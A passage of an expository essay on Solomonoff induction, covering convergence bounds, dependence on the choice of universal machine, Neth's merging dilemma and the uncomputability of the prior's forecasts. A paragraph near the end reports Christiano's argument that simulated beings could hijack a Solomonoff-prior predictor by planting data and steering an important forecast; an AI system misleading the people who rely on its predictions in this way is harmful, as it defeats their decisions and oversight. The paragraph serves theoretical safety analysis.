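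The same reasoning shows that Solomonoff's prior satisfies Putnam's learning condition. Suppose the lamp follows a computable pattern, and L is the length in bits of a program that prints it. M gives every beginning of the pattern a probability of at least 2^(−L), so its total loss never exceeds L points. The loss grows by at least one point each time M gives the actual symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most L times. After that, the right symbol always has a probability above 1/2, and the probability approaches 1. Putnam's proof does not rule this out because it covers only computable methods, and no machine can compute M.

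The mixture also includes all of Carnap's λ-functions with a computable λ. On any data, the loss of Solomonoff's prior exceeds that of c* by at most the length of a program for c* plus a constant that depends on the machine. The same is true of λ = 24 or any other value that is easy to write down. Someone who can't decide on a λ can therefore use Solomonoff's prior and do almost as well as if they had known the best simple value in advance. Vitányi writes in *A General System for Machine Learning* that Solomonoff's results partially resolve the problem of finding a valid prior, since one universal distribution can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions.

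### The convergence theorem

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that his prior also works when the data come from a source governed by chance. Let μ (mu) be the true source, which gives a probability for each next symbol in the light of the earlier ones. At each step, take the error in the forecast for 1 and the error in the forecast for 0, square both and add them. In Hutter's version of the theorem, the expected total of these squared errors, over an endless sequence, is at most

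K(μ) × ln 2,

or about 0.69 times the length of the shortest program for the source. (For M itself, the bound also includes a constant that depends on the machine.)

The proof starts from dominance, which implies that, on average over data from μ, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of someone who knows μ by at most K(μ) points. At each step, the expected extra loss, measured with natural logarithms, is at least the sum of the two squared errors. Adding up the steps gives the theorem. Since the total is finite, the errors shrink to zero, except on a set of sequences to which μ gives probability zero.

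If the shortest program for the source has 100 bits, the squared errors add up to at most 69 on average. The forecast probability of a 1 can therefore be wrong by more than 0.1 on at most about 6,900 symbols on average, out of infinitely many. The theorem does not determine when these errors occur. Many may come after a long period of good forecasts, and a forecaster who doesn't know μ can't tell how many are still to come.

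The theorem also assumes that the source is computable, meaning that some program can calculate its probabilities to any accuracy. The sequence itself need not be computable, and an endless series of fair coin tosses almost never is. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the assumption by arguing that, under the Church–Turing thesis, the computable measures include essentially any conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg objects that the thesis limits what people can calculate by following rules, not what nature can do. The philosopher Colin Howson had made the related point in 2000 that scientists routinely consider hypotheses with continuous parameters, and most values of such a parameter are not computable because there are only countably many programs.

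Sterkenburg is right that the thesis does not support the assumption, but Hutter has a good answer to the worry about continuous parameters. If a lamp shows red with a fixed chance that no program can calculate, the forecasts of Laplace's rule still approach that chance, and the rule itself is computable. The loss of Solomonoff's prior can exceed that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant, so the prior does nearly as well even though the true source is not in the mixture. The assumption matters more for sources that no computable method can track, and Carnap's methods fail on those too.

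### Hutter's claim about universal laws

Hutter argued in 2006, and in more detail in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), that Solomonoff's prior solves several problems that had troubled earlier Bayesians, including Carnap. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still lists a detailed comparison with Carnap's confirmation theory as an open problem.

His first example is that universal laws have zero probability in an infinite population. He points out that a finite population hardly helps, because under Laplace's rule people would have to see most of the world's ravens before they could believe that all of them are black.

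Hutter shows that a small change to the prior keeps a universal law from having zero probability. If half of the prior goes to "every raven is black" and the other half to Laplace's assumption, the law is exactly as probable as in Hintikka's system with α = 0. This requires no theory of computation. But Hintikka had to build in the kind of law he wanted to confirm, and his systems still ignored the order of observations. Solomonoff's prior gives a positive probability to every computable sequence, including Putnam's example in which the prime-numbered places are red. It also treats exceptions as physicists do, since one white raven reduces the probability of the law to zero.

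The toy prior makes this learning look much faster than it is. On a universal machine, a program that prints n 1s followed by a 0 needs little more than the number n, which can be written in roughly log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits. So, apart from a constant factor, the probability of an exception after n 1s can't fall faster than 1/(n × (log₂ n)²). Under Laplace's rule it falls roughly as 1/n, so the two rules may give similar forecasts for the next raven. But the small difference determines whether the law can have a probability above zero, because the probabilities of an exception add up to infinity under Laplace's rule and to a finite sum under Solomonoff's prior. Under Solomonoff's prior they also fall unevenly. A million is easier to describe than most numbers of its size, so an exception after exactly a million 1s is more probable than after most similar numbers.

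"All 1s" is also a simpler kind of law than "all ravens are black". A record of the world mixes ravens with swans and shoes, and infinitely many records are consistent with the raven law. Li concludes that Solomonoff's prior will still confirm the raven law in any computable world where it is true. This follows from a stronger form of the convergence theorem, in which forecasts for the entire future, not only for the next symbol, approach those of the true source. If the law is certain under that source, its probability approaches 1.

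Hutter's first claim therefore holds. However, the prior also gives positive probability to the law that all emeralds are grue, and it favours whichever law, green or grue, has the shorter programs on the chosen machine.

### Regrouping the data

In Hutter's second example, a uniform prior over the possible proportions of balls gives black a different probability depending on whether people record white and coloured balls separately or together. The even split over the lamp's colours has the same problem. Within the λ-continuum, only the overconfident rule with λ = 0 avoids it for every way of grouping the kinds.

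Hutter proves that the weights 2^(−K) change by at most a constant factor under regrouping, or under any other change of description that a short program can carry out. He counts a difference of 100 bits as reasonable, which is a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, in the weights. The same difference amounts to 100 points of loss, enough for one person to be confidently wrong many times while the other is right.

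Even so, the improvement on c* is large, and Solomonoff was right that a richer language no longer outweighs the data. Suppose every marble is black, and its other properties vary like coin tosses. A program for this hypothesis has to include the number of properties, but not a list of their combinations. Going from ten predicates to a thousand makes the program only about ten bits longer and raises the limit on the total squared error by about 7. Under c*, each added predicate doubles the number of black marbles that people need to see.

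Solomonoff's claim to have removed the dependence on language is only partly right. If one person writes a 1 for each green emerald and another writes a 1 for each grue one, then after a thousand green emeralds before the date, both have recorded a thousand 1s. Using the same machine, both forecast another 1, so they disagree about the color of the next emerald after the date, exactly as they did with c*.

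The mistake can last much longer under c* than under Solomonoff's prior. If the emeralds stay green, the second person's record continues with 0s, and under c* they need a thousand of them to get back to a probability of 1/2. Under Solomonoff's prior, "a thousand 1s and then 0s for ever" has a program that contains little more than the number 1,000, which takes about 17 bits. The total loss is therefore at most 17 points plus a constant for the machine. If that constant is small, the second person recovers after a few dozen emeralds at most.

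### Old evidence and new theories

The third problem comes from the philosopher Clark Glymour. By 1915, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the difference that year, and physicists took this as strong support for his theory. But a Bayesian who is already certain of the evidence can't raise a theory's probability by conditioning on that evidence again. It is also unclear what prior probability to give a theory that nobody had thought of when the evidence came in.

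Hutter answers that the prior probability of a theory is 2^(−K), where K is the length of its program, so it doesn't depend on when anyone thought of the theory. Every computable theory is in the mixture from the start, so none has to be added later. He responds to the suspicion that people may tailor a theory to facts they already know by arguing that tailoring makes the program longer. If a theory fits the data only because an extra constant has been set to three decimal digits, that constant takes about ten bits and reduces the prior probability by a factor of about a thousand.

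This is a useful rule for judging theories after the fact, and it gives a good reason to trust Einstein's explanation more than an arbitrary correction to Newton's law. But it removes the original problem by describing a reasoner who could never be in the physicists' position. Someone who used Solomonoff's prior would have had general relativity in the mixture in the 19th century and would have raised its probability as the observations of Mercury came in. In 1915 Einstein discovered by calculation that his equations imply the shift that astronomers had already measured. Someone who used Solomonoff's prior could not learn anything this way, because the prior already takes account of the output of every program.

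## The choice of universal machine in Solomonoff induction

The Solomonoff prior depends on the choice of universal machine, because program lengths differ from one machine to another. It is easy to prove that program lengths on any two universal machines differ by at most a constant, and defenders of the theory often argue from this that the choice hardly matters. But the constant depends on the two machines and can be arbitrarily large.

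### The invariance theorem

Let K_U(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the universal machine U print the string x. If V is another universal machine, there is a constant c, which depends on U and V but not on x, such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every string x.

The proof uses the fact that U can emulate V. Some fixed input of c bits, called an interpreter, makes U run whatever follows as V would. If we put the interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x, U prints x. The combined program has K_V(x) + c bits, so U's shortest program for x can't be longer than that. Swapping U and V gives the corresponding bound on V's shortest program, perhaps with a different constant.

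The interpreter also connects the two priors. Random coin tosses begin with it with probability 2^(−c), and from then on U behaves like V, so

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x).

On any data, then, the total loss of U's prior exceeds that of V's by at most c points.

Solomonoff indicated this result in 1964, and Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin soon found it independently. Kolmogorov wanted to measure how complicated a string is by the length of its shortest program. Sterkenburg reports that Kolmogorov considered the theorem the main discovery because it limited how arbitrary the choice of description method was. The theorem makes some comparisons independent of the machine. On every universal machine, the length of the shortest program for a string of n 1s grows no faster than the logarithm of n, while the length of the shortest program for the results of n coin tosses almost always grows about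 as fast as n.

However, it matters whether people choose their machines before or after the string. If two people fix their machines and then study longer and longer strings, the constant becomes insignificant as program lengths grow without limit. But people who have to forecast from data they already have start with one particular string, and there is always a machine on which that string's shortest program is a single bit and another on which it is a billion bits.

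### Two machines and a hundred 1s

Suppose that on machine U the shortest program for "1s for ever" has 10 bits and the shortest program for "a hundred 1s, then 0s for ever" has 30. We can build a machine U′ that reverses these lengths by giving it three rules:

- If the input begins with ten 0s, print a hundred 1s and then 0s for ever.
- If the input begins with twenty 1s, run the rest of the input as U would.
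- Otherwise, print nothing.

U′ is universal because putting twenty 1s in front of any program for U turns it into a program for U′. On U′, "1s for ever" takes 20 + 10 = 30 bits, while the sequence with the switch takes only 10.

| | Machine U | Machine U′ |
|---|---|---|
| Program for "1s for ever" | 10 bits | 30 bits |
| Program for "a hundred 1s, then 0s" | 30 bits | 10 bits |
| Odds on "1s for ever" before any data | 2^20 to 1 | 1 to 2^20 |
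| Odds on "1s for ever" after a hundred 1s | 2^20 to 1 | 1 to 2^20 |

Conditioning multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to the data. Both hypotheses assigned each of the first hundred 1s a probability of 1, so the odds stay the same. No data before the switch could have favored either hypothesis, because a 0 would have refuted both. If we ignore all other programs, the user of U gives odds of about a million to one that the next symbol is a 1, and the user of U′ gives the same odds that it is a 0. Both have seen the same data and applied Solomonoff's method correctly. This is Goodman's "grue" problem with programs in place of predicates.

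Now suppose that the next symbol is a 1. The user of U′ gave it a probability of about one in a million and so loses 20 points. The observation rules out the program that begins with ten 0s, and every remaining program on U′ is one of U's with twenty 1s in front. The two users therefore make the same forecasts from then on, and the whole 20-point difference allowed by the invariance theorem comes from this one forecast.

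A defender of the theory can point out that this is only one bad forecast in an endless sequence. But a critic can change the hundred to a billion without lengthening the program, because the number is built into the machine. The critic can also change the twenty 1s to a thousand, which makes the user of U′ practically certain of the wrong answer. Other machines spread the error that the constant allows over more forecasts. A constant of 100 allows five errors at odds of a million to one, or a hundred forecasts in which one user gives the right symbol a probability of 1/2 and the other is certain of it.

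### Choosing a machine means choosing weights

A theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, shows exactly how much freedom the choice of machine allows. A program for a universal machine has two parts, a code word that picks out one of all the possible machines and an input for the machine it picks. If we group the programs by their code words, Solomonoff's prior becomes

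M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(i)) × ν_i(x) over all machines i,

where ℓ(i) is the length of the code word for machine i, and ν_i(x) is the probability that this machine's output begins with x when its input is random. This is a mixture of hypotheses, and the lengths of the code words determine the weights.

Conversely, for any mixture whose weights a program can approximate from below, we can build a universal machine that has that mixture as its prior. We write each weight as a sum of powers of 1/2 and give its hypothesis one code word for each term. A weight of 0.75 is 1/2 + 1/4, so its hypothesis gets a one-bit code word and a two-bit code word. Before this proof, researchers knew only that each kind of prior is within a constant factor of the other.

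Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, sharpened the result by showing that every Solomonoff prior is a mixture over the same standard list of hypotheses, with computable weights that add up to exactly 1. Choosing a universal machine therefore amounts to choosing computable prior weights, which is what a Bayesian does anyway. For example, some universal machine gives a weight of 0.9 to "a hundred 1s, then 0s for ever".

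Sterkenburg calls this equivalence a representation theorem and compares it to de Finetti's theorem about exchangeable probabilities, because both show what assumptions about the source of the data are built into a prior. People who use Solomonoff's prior predict as though some computable source were producing the data and they had already assigned each such source a probability.

Carnap's λ leaves much less freedom in the short run than the choice of universal machine does. After a hundred 1s, every rule in the λ-continuum for two kinds gives another 1 a probability between 1/2 and 1. Under Solomonoff's prior, that probability can be arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, depending on the machine.

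Whether Carnap's rules or Solomonoff priors agree more closely among themselves in the long run depends on how we measure agreement. Carnap's rules with finite λ all converge to the same forecasts on every sequence, but Solomonoff priors may not. Sterkenburg proved that for every universal machine there is another, and a sequence, for which the two machines' forecasts never converge. He had mistakenly written the opposite in 2016. Measured by total loss, however, Solomonoff priors stay closer together than Carnap's rules do.

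| Number of 1s in a row | Total loss with λ = 2 | Total loss with λ = 24 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 70.7 | 60.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 190.0 | 170.0 |

The difference between these two λ-rules keeps growing for as long as the 1s continue, whereas the difference between two Solomonoff priors never exceeds a constant, whatever the data. A bad choice of λ can therefore eventually be worse than a bad choice of machine, but this may take an enormously long run of data.

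### Turning observations into bits

Someone has to encode the observations as bits before using a universal machine. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that other inductive problems, such as classifying objects or fitting a curve to measurements, can be treated as sequence prediction. Even if they are right, each problem usually has many possible encodings. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the state of the stock market as an example, but sets this difficulty aside because he thinks the choice of machine raises a more direct difficulty.

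Suppose a lamp can flash red, green or blue, and someone writes 0 for red, 10 for green and 11 for blue. Under the hypothesis that each bit is a fair coin toss, red is twice as probable as green. Someone who gives the short code to blue instead will start out favouring blue. Each person's mixture of hypotheses also includes the one that the three colours are equally likely, so if that is true, both will correct their forecasts after enough flashes, but their early forecasts may differ.

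Some changes of encoding have the same effect as a change of machine. Suppose one person keeps an ordinary record and another swaps 0 and 1 from position 101 onwards. We can attach a device to U that makes the same swap in its output. U and the device together form a universal machine, and its prior for the ordinary record equals U's prior for the altered one. So even if everybody agreed on a machine, much of their earlier disagreement could return if they recorded their observations differently.

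Other encodings lose information. A record that leaves out the weights of marbles can't support a law about weight, whichever machine we use. In the 1990s and 2000s, Solomonoff worked out separate universal distributions for data with no natural order, such as marbles in a bag, which he describes in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*. Anyone who uses these distributions must first judge that order doesn't matter, as Carnap did when he required symmetry.

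### Waiting for the priors to agree

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 that gives the constant's defenders their strongest argument. Suppose two people have different priors, but the first gives probability zero to every event that the second does, and both condition on the same growing data. The theorem implies that the first person should be certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event will shrink to zero. This includes events that depend on the whole future as well as the next symbol.

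Neth applies the theorem to Solomonoff priors, after rescaling them so that their probabilities sum to 1. Any two of these priors dominate each other, so two people who use different ones should both be certain that their forecasts will eventually agree. On this view, the choice of machine affects only the early forecasts, because the data eventually outweigh it.

"Certain" here means that each person gives the exceptions a probability of zero. Sterkenburg's sequence shows that exceptions exist, but Neth points out that Bayesian convergence theorems generally have them. If this were the only limitation, the argument would be good.

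Timing is a bigger difficulty, because the theorem does not fix when the agreement occurs. The users of U and U′ disagree about symbol 101 until they see it. After a few dozen 1s, an onlooker might easily think their forecasts had merged, because both confidently and correctly expect the next symbol to be a 1. Comparing only their next-symbol forecasts at that point would not reveal their disagreement about symbol 101.

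People also have to act on finite data, and for any finite data there are two machines whose users still disagree. Long-run agreement would not have satisfied Goodman either, because he was asking about the next emerald. Users of "green" and "grue" eventually agree under c* too. Merging also requires both people to keep seeing the same data, which is a problem for agents such as AIXI, whose actions affect what they observe. Neth's main argument is that different computable approximations to Solomonoff's prior need not merge at all.

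### Looking for a natural machine

U′ looks rigged because it has a special rule for one sequence. A natural response is to allow only simple machines, or programming languages that people use. Kolmogorov expected the reasonable choices to differ little from one another. In Neth's example, a Python program that prints 0s for ever needs two lines, and one that prints ten 0s and then 1s for ever needs six. A machine with a short list of instructions also has little room for special rules that favour odd sequences. This is sensible practical advice for choosing a machine.

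It is hard to say what makes a machine simple without relying on another machine or language, because the length of a machine's instructions depends on the notation. If a notation has a single symbol for "exchange 0 and 1 after position 100", the altered version of U may have shorter instructions than U. Goodman had earlier made the same point about definitions.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to avoid this circle by comparing the machines with one another. He reasoned that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. In his process, a universal machine reads random bits until they happen to form an interpreter for another universal machine, which then does the same. If the process settled into spending a fixed share of its time on each machine, whichever machine it started with, those shares would give each machine a probability that didn't depend on an initial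 choice.

The idea works when U and U′ are the only machines. If U′ can emulate U with twenty bits but U needs forty to emulate U′, the process is about a million times as likely to move from U′ to U as to move back, so it spends almost all its time on U. But Müller proved that no stable set of shares exists for the class of all computers. He also found a physical interpretation of this failure, which suggested to him that every other attempt to remove the constants must fail too. A smaller class of machines may have stable shares, as any finite group does if its members can all emulate one another, but the result then depends on the choice of class.

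Hutter's weights 2^(−K) are another candidate for a natural choice. He argued that they are the best weights for a universal mixture, because they are always at least a fixed fraction of any other permitted weights. But K depends on a machine, so using these weights cannot remove the choice of machine. Sterkenburg also showed that the property does not single out any Solomonoff prior, because every one of them, including the prior of U′, can be written with weights that have it. The mixture with Hutter's weights is one of the hypotheses on the standard list, so every Solomonoff prior gives it some weight. Sharing out that weight among all the hypotheses in proportion to 2^(−K) gives the prior's weights the property and leaves its forecasts unchanged.

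Someone may still find a convincing reason to prefer one universal machine, but it can't come from the convergence theorem, which holds for all of them.

### The machine as prior knowledge

Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on a machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice of machine, but he later changed his mind. In a 2003 abstract he wrote that good predictions usually need a different universal distribution for each problem domain. In Solomonoff (2009) he treated subjectivity, which he described as the personal experience a statistician has to put into the system, as a desirable feature "rather than a 'Bug'".

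It is attractive to treat the choice of universal machine as a way to encode prior knowledge. An astronomer could use a machine with short instructions for ellipses, and a linguist one with short instructions for grammars. Each would need less data in their own field, and both could still learn any computable pattern. Solomonoff planned to build learning machines in this way. They would start with easy problems, use the solutions to update their probabilities over possible programs, and then move on to harder problems.

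However, the experience behind such a machine is itself data, and Solomonoff had required the sequence to contain all the information anyone wanted to use. If the astronomer adds her earlier observations to the sequence, she needs another machine, which she has to choose before she has any data. If she leaves them out, her machine contains conclusions that she reached by a method the theory does not describe. The theory also provides no way to distinguish her short code for ellipses, which reflects real knowledge, from the short code that U′ has for a hundred 1s followed by 0s, which does not, because both machines are universal.

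A subjective Bayesian could accept all this. It also fits the mathematics better than the search for a natural machine, because the representation theorem shows that choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing a set of prior weights. But Solomonoff had originally complained that Carnap's prior depended on the choice of language, and he later recommended the same kind of dependence. Carnap's views changed in a similar direction. In a 1963 letter to de Finetti, he recalled that before 1950 he had sometimes thought requirements of rationality might eventually single out one function. He now allowed that two reasonable people, or one person at different times, might use different functions.

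### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

It is hard to say why the world should favour simple hypotheses, even though many people find Occam's razor obvious. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi suggest in their textbook on Kolmogorov complexity that Solomonoff's theory supplies a proof of the razor. They write that compression is "almost always the best strategy" in prediction methods of this kind. As Sterkenburg sets out the argument, a preference for simplicity leads to the truth because Solomonoff's predictors favour simple data, meaning data with short programs, and converge to the right forecasts whenever the source is computable.

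He objects that the argument is circular. The representation theorem shows where the circularity lies, because it proves that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the mixtures over all hypotheses in a certain class, which includes every computable source. Under this description, the argument proves only that people who assume a computable source will predict well if the source is computable. Any Bayesian who starts with a list of hypotheses can say the same about that list without appealing to simplicity.

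The mathematics supports him, because convergence requires only that the true hypothesis has some positive weight. Someone who gives a weight of 0.9 to a law with a billion-bit program, and shares the remaining 0.1 among all the other hypotheses, will still converge to the right forecasts if that law is false. Sterkenburg's result about biased coins further weakens the link with simplicity, since the same priors arise when shorter inputs are not always more probable. Wood and colleagues constructed a prior that dominates every hypothesis in the class, and so supports the same convergence theorem, but belongs to no universal machine. It gives the first symbol a probability of exactly one half of being 0 and one half of being 1, which no true Solomonoff prior can do because it always leaves some chance that no symbol will appear.

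A defender could reply that every prior over infinitely many hypotheses has to favour simplicity to some extent. Only finitely many hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, so beyond some program length every hypothesis has less. This holds whichever machine we use to measure length, but it also holds if we rank the hypotheses in any other order, such as an arbitrary list. It means that very complicated hypotheses must have low weights, but it doesn't settle the order of the first few thousand, which could include both "1s for ever" and "a hundred 1s, then 0s".

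The one real advantage of preferring short programs is speed. Because program length limits the total loss, people who use this prior will learn quickly if the patterns around them have short programs on their machine. It is reasonable to hope that they do, and past science gives some encouragement, but this is an assumption about the world. People can use the theory to calculate how much they gain if the assumption is true, but not to justify the assumption without already relying on induction.

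The dispute has returned in research on neural networks. In a 2025 study, Chris Mingard and colleagues examined networks that learn functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. When they set a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a given function fell roughly as 2^(−K̃), where K̃ measures the function's complexity using a common compression method. They suggested exploring a connection with the optimality of Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg thinks it more useful to treat the finding as a bias towards one kind of simplicity and to ask which data it suits. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, so the bias does not seem peculiar to one compression method. Still, no computable learning method can have the universal reliability of Solomonoff's prior, so the comparison with Solomonoff induction can't by itself explain why the networks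 succeed.

A short program can also produce something very complicated. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this might make Solomonoff's prior dangerous to rely on. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of them. If these beings worked out that people elsewhere use the prior to make important decisions, they might copy those people's data into a conspicuous place in their universe and add a continuation of their choosing. The mixture would include a program that simulates their universe and prints what is written in that place. This program would fit the data perfectly until the beings chose to make their continuation differ from the real data. The ordinary explanation needs a program that specifies the laws of our universe and then locates one observer's data within it. Christiano thought the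 beings' program might have the greater weight, because they could pick a place that is easy to specify and concentrate on data that matter for important decisions. Nobody has calculated the lengths of these programs, which also depend on the machine, so the argument shows only that such influence is possible. The loss bound limits how often the beings could mislead anyone, but one bad forecast could be enough if an important decision depended on it.

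## Uncomputability and computable approximations to Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable even after a universal machine has been chosen. This follows from Putnam's proof, because the prior learns every computable pattern and no computable method can do that. Leonid Levin's version of the theory requires only lower semicomputability, a slightly weaker condition that the prior meets but the forecasts derived from it do not.

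### Levin's way around Putnam's proof

No program can list all the computable functions that give an answer for every input, for the same reason that none can list all the computable patterns. If a program could, a machine could use the list to compute a new function, whose answer to input n is 1 more than the nth function's answer to input n. The new function would also give an answer for every input, but it would differ from every function on the list.

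A program can, however, list all Turing machines, including those that run for ever on some inputs, and adding 1 then produces no contradiction. Suppose the machine that adds 1 is seventh on the list. Given input 7, it must compute its own output for input 7 and then add 1, so it never stops, which the list allows.

Sterkenburg presents Levin's semimeasures as the same move for probabilities. No program can list all the computable probability measures, because the list would have to leave out every machine that might stop printing. A list of semimeasures can include these machines. If we feed coin tosses to any machine that prints from left to right, the probabilities of its outputs form a semimeasure, whether or not the machine gets stuck. A list of these machines is therefore also a list of semimeasures. A weighted sum of all the semimeasures on the list is also on the list, and it dominates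 all the others.

A program can approximate any of these semimeasures from below. For Solomonoff's prior M, it runs every input of up to 100 bits for 100 steps and adds up 2^(−ℓ) for each minimal program, of length ℓ, that has printed x. Then it does the same with 200 bits and 200 steps, and so on. The total never falls, and it approaches M(x). But nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is, since a program that is still running may print x later.

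Lower bounds would be enough to compute an ordinary probability measure. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, so if the lower bounds found so far add up to 0.99, none of them can be more than 0.01 too low. The probabilities of a semimeasure add up to an unknown amount that may be less than 1, so the sum of the lower bounds doesn't show how accurate they are. Putnam's proof does not apply to Levin's class because of this missing probability.

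### Forecasts that rise and fall

The predicted probability that a 1 follows the string x is M(x1)/M(x). As the program approximating M runs longer, its estimates of both numbers rise, so the ratio can rise or fall. Suppose that after 100 steps one program with weight 1/32 has printed x followed by a 1, and another with weight 1/32 has printed x followed by a 0. A third, slower program with weight 1/8 prints x after 1,000 steps and a 1 after 10,000.

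| Steps | Estimate of M(x) | Estimate of M(x1) | Estimated forecast for a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2/32 | 1/32 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 6/32 | 1/32 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 6/32 | 5/32 | 0.83 |

Other programs are still running after 10,000 steps, so 0.83 may not be the final value either. Forecasts of this kind are called limit-computable because the estimates eventually settle on the right forecast, but no one can be sure at any point that they are getting closer.

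| Level | What a program can produce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The value, to any accuracy requested | Forecasts of Laplace's rule |
| Approximable from below | Lower bounds that rise to the value | M(x) |
| Limit-computable | Estimates that may rise and fall before settling on the value | M(x1)/M(x) |

If the forecasts for 0 and 1 are scaled up so that they add up to 1, no program can approximate both from below. Each lower bound would give an upper bound for the other forecast, so both forecasts would be computable, which Putnam's proof rules out.

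### Blocks of 1s separated by 0s

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that the forecasts are not approximable from below. Sterkenburg later found a simpler proof, using the construction Putnam had used against methods that satisfy his weaker computability condition. If a program could approximate the forecasts for a 1 from below, another program could search for a possibly empty run of 1s after which the lower bound for another 1 exceeds 1/2, write that run followed by a 0, and repeat this forever.

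Each search ends, because adding 1s forever to what the program has written so far would give a computable sequence, and Solomonoff's prior learns every computable sequence. The program therefore produces a computable, endless string of blocks of 1s separated by single 0s. But just before every 0, the prior gives a 1 a probability above 1/2, so it never learns this string. This contradicts the fact that it learns every computable sequence, so no program can approximate the prior's forecasts from below.

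The toy prior over three kinds of program shows why the searches need a prior that learns everything. Before any symbols, the probability of a 1 is 9/32. After one 1, the probability of another is 2/3, so the string begins 1, 0. The probability of a 1 is then 2/3 again, so the next symbol is 0. After 1, 0, 0, only the copying program still fits, and it gives each symbol a probability of 1/2 forever. The search never ends, because the toy machine has no program for "1, 0, 0, then 1s forever".

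We can also run the construction on Solomonoff's prior, using estimates that a program can compute, which rise and fall. The program writes a 0 as soon as an estimate of the probability of a 1 exceeds 1/2. The resulting string is again computable, so the prior's predictions converge to it and, from some point on, give every 0 a probability above 1/2. After that point, any estimate that makes the program write a 0 must therefore be too high, and would have fallen below 1/2 if the program had waited.

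### Why a higher level does not help

A machine can produce estimates that converge to a limit-computable forecast. If that is enough to make a forecasting method acceptable, then a universally optimal method would have to do nearly as well as every limit-computable method.

No limit-computable method can do this. The limit-computable values are exactly those that a machine could compute if it could look up whether any given program ever stops. Given these answers, Putnam's string-building machine can calculate each forecast of Solomonoff's prior and write a symbol to which the prior gives a probability of at most 1/2. The resulting string is limit-computable, so some limit-computable method predicts every symbol correctly, while Solomonoff's prior loses at least one point per symbol.

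Mathematicians have defined an endless series of higher levels of computability, where a machine at each level can look up the answers to harder questions. Sterkenburg points out that the two proofs together cover every level. Putnam's simple proof works when a machine with access to such answers can compute the forecasts, and the proof with blocks of 1s works when the machine can only approximate the forecasts from below.

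A limit-computable method would also be awkward to use in practice. A forecaster has to give a number before the next symbol arrives, and so has to stop improving the estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, so it fails to predict some computable pattern. If no program could make these decisions, it is hard to see how a person could.

Solomonoff's prior still learns every computable pattern, and Jaakko Hintikka remarked in 1965 that any optimal inductive strategy would have to be uncomputable. But Sterkenburg asks why anyone who gives up computability should still want Levin's semimeasures. A mixture of all the computable measures learns the same patterns, its probabilities add up to 1, and it rests on the simpler assumption that the source of the data is computable. Levin's larger class was attractive because it seemed to contain its own best forecaster,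 but this is true only of the priors, not of the prediction rules derived from them.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff's theory usually answer that nobody needs the exact prior. A program can approximate it by ignoring very long inputs, stopping after a fixed number of steps, and using whatever it has found. With more computing time, it can raise both limits.

Neth argues that this answer undermines defenders' answer to another objection, which concerns the choice of machine. They answer that objection by citing the merging theorem, which applies only if neither person rules out anything the other considers possible. Exact Solomonoff priors meet this condition, but nobody can use them. The computable approximations people can use may not meet it, because each gives probability zero to some computable sequence, by Putnam's argument, and the sequence may differ between approximations.

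The machines U and U′ from the example with a hundred 1s show what can go wrong. On U, "1s for ever" takes 10 bits and "a hundred 1s, then 0s for ever" takes 30, while on U′ the lengths are reversed. Suppose two people ignore all programs longer than 25 bits. For simplicity, suppose also that their only other hypothesis is a fair coin.

| | Approximation using U | Approximation using U′ |
|---|---|---|
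| Hypotheses | 1s for ever; fair coin | A hundred 1s, then 0s; fair coin |
| Forecast for a 1 after a hundred 1s | Almost 1 | Almost 0 |
| Forecast for a 1 after 101 1s | Almost 1 | 1/2 |
| Forecast for a 1 after a million 1s | Almost 1 | 1/2 |

With the exact priors, the user of U′ made one terrible forecast and then agreed with the user of U, because "1s for ever" still had a small weight in the mixture. The 25-bit limit removes that hypothesis, so the user of U′ now loses another point with every further 1, and the two users' forecasts never converge, however much evidence they share.

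Neth uses a theorem that Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018. If one person's prior gives positive probability to something that another person's prior gives probability zero, the first person must give positive probability to polarisation, in which the largest difference between their probabilities approaches 1. In the example, polarisation happens if the 1s never stop, because the user of U becomes almost certain that all future symbols are 1s, while the user of U′ still gives this a probability of zero.

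Defenders could allow only approximations that rule out the same things. Such approximations would merge, but defenders would have to agree in advance that certain computable patterns are impossible, which is the kind of assumption Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid. Agreeing on a machine would not ensure that approximations merge, because people can approximate the same prior in different ways.

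A defender may also say that she uses the approximation only to calculate, and that her real probabilities are those of the exact prior. Neth doubts that anyone can have such probabilities, because a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior.

His argument shows only that agreement is not guaranteed. Two approximations that share many hypotheses will still both make good forecasts whenever one of the shared hypotheses is true. Bayesian statisticians normally reach agreement this way, and a subjective Bayesian would not expect more. But this agreement depends on assumptions people already share, so defenders can't use it to show that the choice of machine doesn't matter.

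### Solomonoff's prior as a gold standard

In his 1997 memoir, Solomonoff wrote that his prior could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems" even though no machine can compute it. Similarly, nobody has perfectly consistent beliefs, but it still makes sense to remove contradictions when we find them. On this view, machine learning makes progress by approximating Solomonoff's prior more closely as computers become faster.

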